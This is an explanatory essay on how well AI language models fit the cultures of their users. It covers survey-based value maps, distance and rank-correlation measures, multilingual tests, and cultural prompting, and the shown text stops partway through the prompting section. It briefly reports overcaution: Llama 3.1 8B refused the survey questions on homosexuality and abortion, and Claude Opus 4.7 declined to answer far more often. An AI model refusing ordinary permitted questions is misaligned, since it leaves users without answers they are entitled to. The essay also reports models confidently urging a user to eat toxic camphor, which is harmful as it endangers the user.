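# Cultural alignment of AI systems worldwide: why language coverage and cultural prompting fall short, and what is proposed instead

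## What cultural alignment means and how it is measured

Cultural alignment is the degree to which an AI system's knowledge, judgements and manner fit those of the people it serves. The term comes mostly from research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can converse in many languages. One concern is that many of the largest developers are American companies. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that these companies train their models mostly on English text and employ American workers to rate the answers. Researchers want to know whether a model that can write good Persian, Tamil or Danish also behaves acceptably to the people who speak those languages, and what developers should do where it does not.

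A reply can be fluent and polite but still culturally wrong. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a trip, he is practising *taarof*, the Iranian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals. He expects the passenger to insist on paying, so it is wrong to thank him warmly and accept. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. An off-the-shelf classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite. But in the scenarios that called for taarof, only 41.7% of its replies did what Persian custom required, close to the 42.3% for people with no Iranian background and far below the 81.8% for native Persian speakers. The scenarios were in English and named Iran as the setting. Translating them into Persian raised every model's score, GPT-4o's by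 33 points, but none reached the level of the native speakers.

Those models are old by now, but newer ones make similar mistakes. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) showed three leading commercial models a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil, "Can I eat this?" Camphor, which Hindu households burn in worship, is toxic to swallow. All three models mistook the cubes for sugar, and at least two told the user to go ahead and eat them. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions written from local material in many languages, 47% of all wrong answers misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, typically in a fluent explanation that gave the reader no hint of the error.

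### What counts as culture

Researchers don't agree on what a culture is, which makes it harder to measure how well a model fits one. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used proxies, which are easy to count and stand in for culture. A proxy can be a kind of person (Indonesians, Muslims, the middle class) or a kind of topic (food, kinship, etiquette), and most studies combine one of each. Researchers nearly always define the kind of person by language or location. *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy and 22.2% used a country or region.

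That habit doesn't fit well with how people describe their own culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, asked respondents which three of 19 identities mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first at 48%, ahead of family (39%) and nationality (36%). Ethnicity or tribe was picked by 70% of Nigerian respondents and 12% of Italian respondents. Van Liemt and colleagues call culture an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people continually dispute its proper definition, and their results support that description.

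Anthropologists distinguish between thin and thick description. A thin description records from the outside what members of a group do or believe. A thick one includes their own account of the situation and their reasons for acting as they do. For example, "Iranian guests refuse food twice and accept the third time" is a thin description, and a newcomer could not tell from it which offers are ritual and which are sincere.

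A workable division has come into use all the same. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 prominent tests of language models and sorted them by what each takes culture to be:

- Culture as knowledge: facts, foods, holidays and symbols that a person can recall or recognise.
- Culture as preference: moral, social and political attitudes that a group shares, usually as surveys record them.
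- Culture as dynamics: what people do in a particular situation, which depends on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Taarof belongs here.
- Culture as bias: stereotypes about a group that a model may repeat or reinforce.

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) applied these labels to 5.6 million pieces of training, test and conversation data. They labelled a request to explain the festival of Baisakh Purnima as knowledge, a British user's regret about Brexit as preference, and a shy traveller's question about how to approach Americans as dynamics. They used the bias label for a question that asked which of two people at a courthouse, Tanisha Jackson or Jenny Huynh, abstains from drugs, and gave no information to distinguish them except their names.

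The boundaries between these parts are not clear-cut. AlKhamissi and colleagues class NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, under preference, while Sahu and colleagues class it under dynamics. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same samples, agreement on the culture label ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The division is still worth keeping, because a model can do well on one part and badly on another. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven fairly small models that work in Persian. They averaged 77% on factual questions about Iranian culture but 55% on scenarios in which they had to apply a custom, such as working out why a mother forbids melon to a feverish son. Some models approved both of standing up when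 elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort.

### Where a model could pick up a culture

A model can acquire or lose any of this at several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web, and picks up the facts and attitudes common in those pages. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the stages of post-training that turn it into a better one. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples that pair a written task with a good response. In preference tuning, people choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and training then rewards the model for producing answers of the preferred kind. In some popular datasets, another AI model makes the choice. Reasoning training, the most recent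 addition, teaches the model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, often on mathematics problems.

Culture can influence a model differently at each of these stages. During pretraining, a model might process thousands of Persian conversations in which nobody accepts the first offer. During preference tuning, raters from other cultures might mark such a refusal down as evasive. An instruction from the user ("answer as an Iranian would") comes after training and does not change the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

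### The World Values Survey and its map

Many studies that quantify cultural alignment measure only preferences, using survey answers as the standard. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses the answers of real survey participants as its gold standard and a model's similarity to them as a proxy for its cultural knowledge. This is much narrower than the definition at the start, because a model could reproduce every Iranian survey answer and still accept the free taxi ride.

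Those answers usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), in which social scientists have questioned national samples about religion, family, politics and morals since the early 1980s. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) reports seven rounds, more than 120 societies and 290 questions. The WVS dates its eighth round to 2024–2026, so studies that rely on the earlier rounds compare current models with somewhat older answers. Researchers often merge the data with the European Values Study, which includes many of the same questions.

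The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed this material into a map of the world's values based on ten items. Respondents rate their happiness, their national pride, the importance of God in their lives, and how far homosexuality and abortion can be justified. They also say whether they trust most people, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether they have signed a petition or might. The last two items are small indexes, one of national priorities and one of the qualities children should learn at home. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the weighted combinations of the ten answers along which people differ most, and the top two become the map's axes.

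The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security, conformity, distrust) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, participation). The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. Together, the two axes account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

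*Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats societies that lie close together on the map as having similar values, and no position as better than another. But World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the shift of richer and better educated populations towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". The map's own makers therefore see one corner as more advanced, which matters to anyone using the map as an impartial yardstick for AI.

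Placing a model on the map takes a few steps, which Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, set out and later studies have copied. They told a model that it was an average human being, gave it one of the ten questions at a time and allowed only a number, a letter or a short list of choices in reply. They did this with ten versions of the opening line, among them "a typical person" and "a world citizen". For each answer they subtracted the survey's mean for that question and divided by its standard deviation, which put the model on the same footing as the human respondents. They then applied the weights from the human data to get two sums, PC1 and PC2, and converted these to the units of the published map:

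x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The average over the ten versions is the model's point. Its cultural distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their two points:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

For a sense of scale, GPT-4o lay 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models. Ten produced usable points, all in the self-expression half of the map, including those of the Chinese models. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39). Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, so it could not be placed on the map. These coordinates are less reliable than they look, because changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

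Rystrøm and colleagues define cultural alignment as reproducing the spread of values in a population. Instead of using the map, they compare the share of human respondents in favour on each topic with the model's share. To get the model's share, they ask it to imagine surveying ten random people on the topic and to write out the replies, which a second model labels as for or against. They avoid direct questions because models agree too readily when asked for their opinion. They also leave countries out of the prompts, reasoning that users seldom state their nationality, and treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane.

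The country and the model then each have a list of shares, one per topic. Spearman's rank correlation compares only how the two lists rank the topics from most to least popular. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, interviewers ask people in two countries whether they agree with three statements, and researchers obtain the corresponding shares of agreement from a model.

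| Share in favour (invented figures) | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| I have signed a petition or might do so | 56% | 30% | 54% |
| God is important in my life | 52% | 84% | 60% |

In a toy version of the map, the horizontal position is the average of the first two shares, and the vertical position is 100 minus the third, so higher means more secular. The real procedure uses ten items with unequal weights, although *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) also uses equal weights so that the same arithmetic applies to people and models. Country A lands at (58, 48), Country B at (20, 16) and the model at (52, 40). The model's distance is √(6² + 8²) = 10 from Country A and √(32² + 24²) = 40 from Country B, so on this measure it resembles Country A much more closely.

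Rank correlation reverses the verdict. People in Country A favour the statement on homosexuality most and the one on God least. The model has them the other way round, with petitions in the middle both times. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a topic's two ranks and n the number of topics. Against Country A the differences are 2, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. Against Country B every difference is zero and ρ = 1, even though the model puts support for homosexuality at five times its true level there.

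Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Distance depends on levels of support, and errors on different questions can cancel out before the model's position is plotted on the map. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a model that set every share 15 points too high would still get a perfect score. The example exaggerates the conflict because ρ can take only four values with three topics, and a real study uses many more topics. Still, "aligned with Country A" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

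In Rystrøm and colleagues' data, most pairs of countries have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 (using Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the shares themselves). A model could therefore score quite well against Denmark by reproducing opinions that Danes have in common with almost everyone.

### Averages and the people behind them

A country's position on the map summarises its people's answers, so a model can match that position without answering as any of them would. In another invented case, half of a country answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the other half answers 10. The average is 6, and a model that answers 6 every time matches it exactly, although nobody in the country gave that answer. Comparing the percentage of answers in favour would reveal the mismatch, since if 6 counts as in favour, the model would be at 100% and the country at 50%. But that percentage cannot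 distinguish a country whose people disagree mildly from one whose people are bitterly opposed.

Something similar happens with real models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how individual survey respondents had answered questions, including one on whether vaccines are safe. Gemini 3 Flash was off by only 0.05 points on average, yet it put 63% of its predictions in a single category. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. On the vaccine question, 26% of respondents were neutral and 4% disagreed, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them would agree. Some narrowing is normal when predicting from a handful of personal traits, and a conventional statistical model in the same study also narrowed the spread, but this is still a problem for users whose views are left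 out.

Some researchers therefore compare whole distributions of answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, uses two measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the model's answers are distributed exactly like the population's, and both reach their maximum when the two have no answer in common, as with the model that always says 6. These measures are stricter than comparing averages, and they suit countries better because people within a country disagree. In Parrish and colleagues' project, even among raters recruited to judge what is acceptable in their own country, agreement was only moderate in India, Pakistan and Taiwan.

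A good score on any of these measures shows only that a model matches what it was compared with. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) states that moving closer to the survey answers does not make a model morally or politically correct, nor does it make those answers an ideal to aim for. The measures therefore don't settle what developers should do, and there are four main views on that question. The first is that the gap is basically one of language and will close as models learn more languages and learn them better. The second is that capable models already know enough about most cultures, so a user or developer need only name the one to follow. The third is that instructions can't bring out what a model never learned in training, so culture has to enter through local data, local tests and the people who direct them. The fourth is that the goal itself is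 doubtful, because a model that faithfully matches a culture may also present its members with a stereotype of themselves.

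## The view that better language coverage will close the gap

Sixty signatories announced a joint commitment on 21 September 2026 to make AI work in more of the world's languages. The Gates Foundation, an American charity, convened the group, which includes Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Unicef, the World Bank, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. According to the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak languages under-represented in today's models to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years.

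The signatories plan to build shared language data under open licences, develop tests that track progress, turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use, and reach people in ways that protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's authority over data about it or from it). They have not yet settled how the coalition will govern itself and have a year to do so, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

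The plan covers more than fluency. The signatories want local ownership of the work and benefits for the communities that take part, and they warn in their press release that dialect, idioms and "cultural context" can change what a sentence means. But the goal itself is about access and includes no target for cultural alignment.

The case for access is strong, but it often comes with a further claim that as models get better at a language, they will also come to fit the people who speak it. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a similar assumption among developers, that larger and more capable models trained on more data will be easier to align. Tests have given less support to the claim about alignment.

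### Access, text and scale

People can't benefit from a tool that doesn't work in their language. About 5% of people speak English as their first language. Yet English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers in poorer countries have comparatively little text online. In ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". The same story gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. A model could translate her words literally as "thrown away water", and a health worker who read that might not realise she was in labour.

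Even in some of the largest languages, AI systems perform worse than in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, and nearly all of them did best in English. The losses were concentrated in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The strongest agents lost little on some kinds of task. On tasks that tested adaptability, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.6 in English and averaged 73.0 in the other languages. Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored significantly lower in almost every other language than in English.

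In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much the language gap reduces AI use. They compared 147 countries and economies, grouped by how much digital text exists in each one's dominant language. In countries with a low-resource language, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that difference is associated with poverty and poor infrastructure. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers attributed 2.1 percentage points to language. On that estimate, about 12% of working-age people in these countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, instead of 10%. That is a relative increase of about a fifth, though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 4% to 38%.

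The researchers sort countries only roughly. Nigeria counts as a high-resource country, presumably because its official language is English, although many Nigerians speak Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo at home. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although they list Indonesian in the middle group. They report that other ways of sorting gave similar or larger effects. More basically, the estimate can't distinguish a model that writes a language badly from one that writes it well but gets the customs wrong, since either could put people off.

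Language is also only one of several obstacles. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in rich countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. It lists language alongside the cost of mobile data, weak digital skills and a lack of computing power. In poorer countries, a five-gigabyte data package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget.

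Coverage also has to include speech. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* points out that many African languages are mainly spoken, and that people who can read often learned to in English or French. A text-only chatbot is of little use to them in their own language. For the same reason, Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across all of India's districts, including rarely written dialects.

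Coverage could also improve cultural alignment directly. People write about their weddings, funerals and food in their own language, so a model that reads more Tamil will usually learn more about Tamil life. Models do score higher on cultures with a large online presence. On BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, the gap between well and poorly represented cultures reached 57 percentage points. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) call this the strongest quantitative link yet between a culture's presence in data and a model's performance on that culture.

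Finally, models keep improving. On *MSQA*, the test of local facts mentioned earlier, OpenAI's score rose from 45.4 with GPT-5.2 to 50.9 with GPT-5.4 and 55.6 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's rose from 40.4 with V3.2 to 50.8 with V4 Pro. The cause of these gains can't be determined from the scores, and better language skills may have contributed little. Still, a supporter of better language coverage can reasonably question the need for a separate remedy when the problem is already shrinking.

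### Does alignment follow language ability?

Rystrøm and colleagues tested the stronger claim directly, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, while Portuguese has two national populations with quite different values, in Brazil and Portugal, and English has many. If models absorb values from pretraining text, their answers in Danish should resemble those of Danes, even though Danish is a small part of that text. If post-training sets their values, the Danish answers should lean American, because that stage relies mostly on English.

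The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers ran the imaginary polls described earlier with every model in every language, on topics such as abortion and the environment. They collected 300 replies for every pairing of model and language, and between 111 and 299 of these were usable.
2. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the imagined respondents, and could also mark them as neither for nor against. Seven for, one against and two neither gives a share in favour of 7/8, or 87.5%. The researchers labelled 200 statements by hand as a check, and the model agreed with them on 91%.
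3. They compared the model's shares with the real ones by rank correlation, which gave an alignment score for each country.
4. They took each model's results on standard language tests as its multilingual capability.
5. They used a regression to estimate how alignment changes with capability.

In simplified form, the regression is

alignment = a + b × consistency + c × capability + error

where a is a baseline for each model, and b is a separate number for each language. Consistency is how well a model's answers agree when it gets the same topic again. It has to be in the equation because erratic answers lower any correlation, so a model could seem to improve culturally merely by becoming steadier. The number that matters is c, which the researchers estimated separately for each family of models in each language. If c is positive, the models in that family that are better at languages also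 match the population better.

The study covered three model families. Gemma 2 (from Google) and OLMo 2 (from the research institute AI2) are open models that come in several sizes, which makes it possible to measure the effect of scale. The OpenAI series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) makes it possible to compare successive commercial releases.

| Effect of capability on alignment (c) | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
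|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

Gemma's four results all fit the coverage view's prediction and are statistically significant. OLMo's results fit it in two languages. OpenAI's don't fit it in any language, and in Portuguese its models with better language ability matched people's values less well. If alignment simply followed from language ability, the direction of the relationship would not depend on who built the model.

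Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold. A weak model gains from better language skills because it starts to understand what it is being asked. Past a certain point, the preferences of developers and raters may matter more, which would explain why the small open models gained and OpenAI's did not. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test it. They also studied only nine models, three per family, so each number in the table comes from comparing three models, however many replies each one gave.

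Noise was a large problem throughout. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the human survey data, consistency was between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models generally scored lower, even in English. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues said that consistency predicts alignment better than multilingual capability does. They left this claim out of the published abstract, although the effect of consistency is still large in the results. Abdoli and colleagues still repeat the claim. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be perfectly consistent, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to read the claim as advice to make models steadier.

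The most encouraging result for the coverage view comes from a second comparison, which tested whether each model was closer to American values or to those of the countries where the language is native. All nine models were closer to American values in English and Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. So even models built largely on English text did not answer like Americans in every language. Rystrøm and colleagues take this as support for the idea that text from a single culture can counteract a lean toward American values.

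I expect a blend of cultures in English, and the United States produces much of the English on the web. Portuguese is harder to explain. Models have far more text to learn from in Portuguese than in Danish, and it isn't obvious why a mixture of Brazilian and Portuguese opinion would be closer to American opinion than to either source.

The Danish and Dutch results may also reflect most models' general lean towards the secular, self-expressive values of northern Europe. On the values map, GPT-4o's nearest neighbours included Finland. A model with that lean would look more Danish than American in any language. The lean can't fully explain the results, because the models' answers differed more between languages than within one. Rystrøm and colleagues propose a follow-up with languages such as Japanese and Swahili to rule out a European effect. The follow-up would also need newer models, since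 the OpenAI series they tested ends with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

### A newer test, of facts

*MSQA*, from July 2026, tests 21 much stronger models. Its developers, at ByteDance, Nanjing University and two other groups, wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by translating information it had learned in English. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from local encyclopedias, official documents, dictionaries and forums, in English and ten other languages, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Malay. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. One question is how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a Murut Kolor funeral, for a man and for a woman. Another is where and when the first congress of Tver's zemstvo doctors opened (in Tver, on 7 June 1871).

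Every model answered every question five times. The overall score combines the share of all questions that a model got right with the share it got right when it committed itself to an answer:

score = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

where C is the first share and A the second. This penalises both wrong answers and frequent refusals to answer.

| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
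| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 49.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, including its own, which is a potential conflict of interest. People who checked 600 of its verdicts agreed with 98% of them, and it did not grade its own answers more leniently than those of other models.

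The same model could do well in one language and badly in another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. The developers attribute this to patchy cultural knowledge, but caution is at least as likely a reason, because the model's predecessor scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and the newer model declined to answer more than twice as often. For a user, "I don't know" is much better than a confident mistake, but the overall score only partly reflects that.

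In the developers' comparison, models ranked differently on *MSQA* than on two established tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA in English and Chinese SimpleQA. A version of Qwen 3.5 Plus came second on both older tests but eighth on *MSQA*, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh on SimpleQA to third. This shows that a model's factual knowledge in one language is a poor guide to its knowledge in eleven. It doesn't show that a model can be fluent in a language but lack cultural knowledge, because neither of the older tests measures fluency.

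In a small control experiment, the models' direct answers scored 21.1 when the questions were in the original language and 25.5 when they were translated into English. If language had been the main problem, translation should have helped much more. The models could process the questions well enough but lacked the information to answer them. The developers also searched for English sources that directly answered the 913 non-English questions, and found them for only 43.

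So the missing knowledge is mostly in local-language text, which is an argument for language coverage that includes it. A comparison of two small models also supports this, although it used only 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, a model built with French in mind, got 11 of them right (13.1%), against 3 (3.6%) for a general multilingual model of the same size.

### Confident, unsteady and hard to correct

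Wrong answers would do less harm if models reported low confidence in them. *MSQA* asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. A model that reported 95% confidence in every answer and was right 45% of the time would have an error of 50 points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, at 34.1, and Qwen3-Next reached 68.2. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

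Asking a question again doesn't settle which answer is right. The team sampled up to 32 answers to each question and found that models often gave the right answer in some attempts and a wrong one in others. A user normally sees one attempt and can't tell whether it is right. Web search helped only some models. It raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and one of ByteDance's models by four to five points but didn't improve DeepSeek V3.2's. Some local sources are hard for search engines to find, and models sometimes failed to use the right page when they had it. The team couldn't connect Gemini 3.1 Pro to the same search system, so the effect on the strongest model is unknown.

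All these figures look worse than results from everyday use would, because of how the developers chose the questions. They put each candidate question to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao five times, and reviewers reconsidered any that the models answered correctly more than three times. Some of those questions stayed in, but the procedure favours ones that models get wrong. This lowers accuracy and makes models look more overconfident. It also makes languages hard to compare. The Japanese questions include more difficult history and the Thai ones are easier, while GPT-5.5 did better in French, Russian and Korean than in English. There is no score for ordinary native speakers, many of whom would surely struggle with questions like the one about the doctors of Tver.

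*MSQA* does not measure values or manners either. Its developers consider local knowledge necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment, and they give invented examples of how a gap could matter in practice. A shopping assistant might recommend a condolence envelope tied with a bow-shaped knot, which in Japan is used for happy events that people hope will happen again. A model might also have learned the rule about knots and still fail to apply it when a grieving customer asks for something pretty.

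Companies have since released stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. *CineSubBench* (September 2026) tests it and other models on film subtitles in several languages. The models have to retell the story and make cultural predictions, such as the film's age rating. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at retelling stories across languages, scoring 3.39 out of 5, but a Gemini model was the best at predicting age ratings and got only 33.8% exactly right. Age ratings are a narrow stand-in for culture, but this is another case in which the model that understood the text best was not the best at predicting how people would receive it.

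### One language, several cultures

Counting languages also hides differences within them. Arabic has more than 450 million speakers in 22 countries, and everyday Arabic differs a good deal from the formal written language. In July 2026, Abdoli and colleagues tested three models on 103 questions in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, about half on language and half on culture. Native speakers wrote the questions and graded the answers. They added points for what a good answer should contain and subtracted them for errors, so a bad enough answer could score below zero.

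One question was about what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. Iraqis name the notes after their colours, red and green. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, gave neither name, called the larger note by a word that means 250 dinars, and attributed the custom to inflation after 2003. It earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26, for a score of −70%.

| Average score | Egyptian, language | Egyptian, culture | Iraqi, language | Iraqi, culture |
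|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 67% | 32% | 17% |
| Muse Spark | 73% | 64% | −23% | −23% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8% | 19% | −8% | −9% |

The large gap between Egypt and Iraq may reflect differences between the graders more than between the models. The Iraqi graders were stricter. They recorded customs or terms attributed to the wrong place or meaning about 117 times as often as the Egyptian graders did. They recorded invented facts, which leave less room for leniency, only 1.7 times as often. Comparisons within a dialect are safer. Gemini did much better on Egyptian language than on Egyptian culture, as one would expect if fluency exceeds cultural knowledge. Grok showed the opposite pattern, with much lower scores. These differences suggest a pattern but don't prove it, because each answer had only one grader and each column used different questions.

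### Where coverage helps and where it stops

Language coverage is necessary for cultural alignment. People who can't use a system get nothing from its cultural knowledge, and much cultural knowledge exists only in text or speech produced by people who don't speak English. In the training data that Sahu and colleagues labelled, adding languages brought in cultural knowledge from more places, though it didn't guarantee a balance between those places. The Danish and Dutch results fit the idea that a language can carry some of its speakers' values.

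How a model learns a language matters, however. Developers can train a model to write good Arabic using text machine-translated from English, but Abdoli and colleagues cite research that attributes the weak local knowledge of many Arabic models to such data. A model trained this way would count towards a coverage target even though it still described life elsewhere. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of research on models for poorer countries, likewise treats fluency and respect for a community's norms as separate requirements.

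Adapting a model to a region's languages doesn't guarantee that it knows the region's culture either. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had people grade answers in Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria, and score the quality of the language separately from the truth and depth of the content. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose model, scored five times as high on knowledge as the next best model. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, was in the middle group with GPT-4o mini. The human graders covered only 59 questions, but their results don't suggest that a specialised model necessarily knows the culture better.

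Users can also try to supply the culture themselves, through the language of a prompt or an instruction to adopt a persona. Both can change a model's cultural output, according to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), which recommends that researchers test language coverage and cultural competence separately. The Gates Foundation's coalition has promised tests that measure "real gains" and will soon have to decide whether to test the two separately. If it translates those tests from English, a model could pass them in Igbo or Iraqi Arabic without knowing what speakers of those languages call their money.

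## The view that a model can be told which culture to follow

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. For example, someone who wants an answer that suits Jordan can ask the model to answer as a Jordanian would. A user can type the instruction into a chat, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

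Tao and colleagues, who did most to popularise the idea of telling a model which culture to follow, compare it with two alternatives. One is to write to the model in the local language. But Arabic, Spanish and English are each shared by many cultures, so the language doesn't tell the model which one to follow. Nor does this help people who must write in English at work but would rather express their own values than American ones. The other is to train a model further on local material, as a Swedish institute has done, but few organisations can afford this. An instruction costs almost nothing, works in any language the model can read, needs no retraining and lets the user choose the culture. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, add that many companies build products on someone else's model, serve customers from several cultures and are unlikely to train a separate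 model for each culture.

People who hold this view assume that a capable model has already learned enough about most cultures to answer as their members would, even though its default answers don't show it. Tao and colleagues cite a description of language models as "compression algorithms" for human culture. If that is right, naming a country in the prompt should be enough to retrieve what the model has stored about its culture.

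### The first large test

Tao and colleagues published their test in the journal PNAS Nexus in September 2024. They put the ten questions behind the values map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They first located each model on the map without naming a country. Then they repeated the questions for each of 107 countries and territories, changing only the opening line. For Thailand, that line described the model as an "average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They again averaged over ten wordings, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one.

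| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Share of countries the model moved closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three later models, the instruction cut the average distance by more than a third and helped with 71% to 81% of countries. The most striking example was Jordan. GPT-4o's default answers were further from Jordan than from any other country, at 4.10, and naming Jordan reduced the distance to 0.36. A drop that large can't be luck, so GPT-4o must contain a good deal of information about how Jordanians answer these questions.

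The last column of the table counts the countries a model moved closer to but doesn't show how far it moved. GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of them, but its average gain was only 0.28. The remaining distances were also large. GPT-4o's, at 1.57, was about the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

### Why Finland got worse

For the other 19% to 29% of countries, naming the country in the prompt either didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o did worst with Finland, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland went from within 0.6 of the model to more than 2.2 away, and Taiwan's distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94. Except for Taiwan, the model was already close to these countries before the prompt named them.

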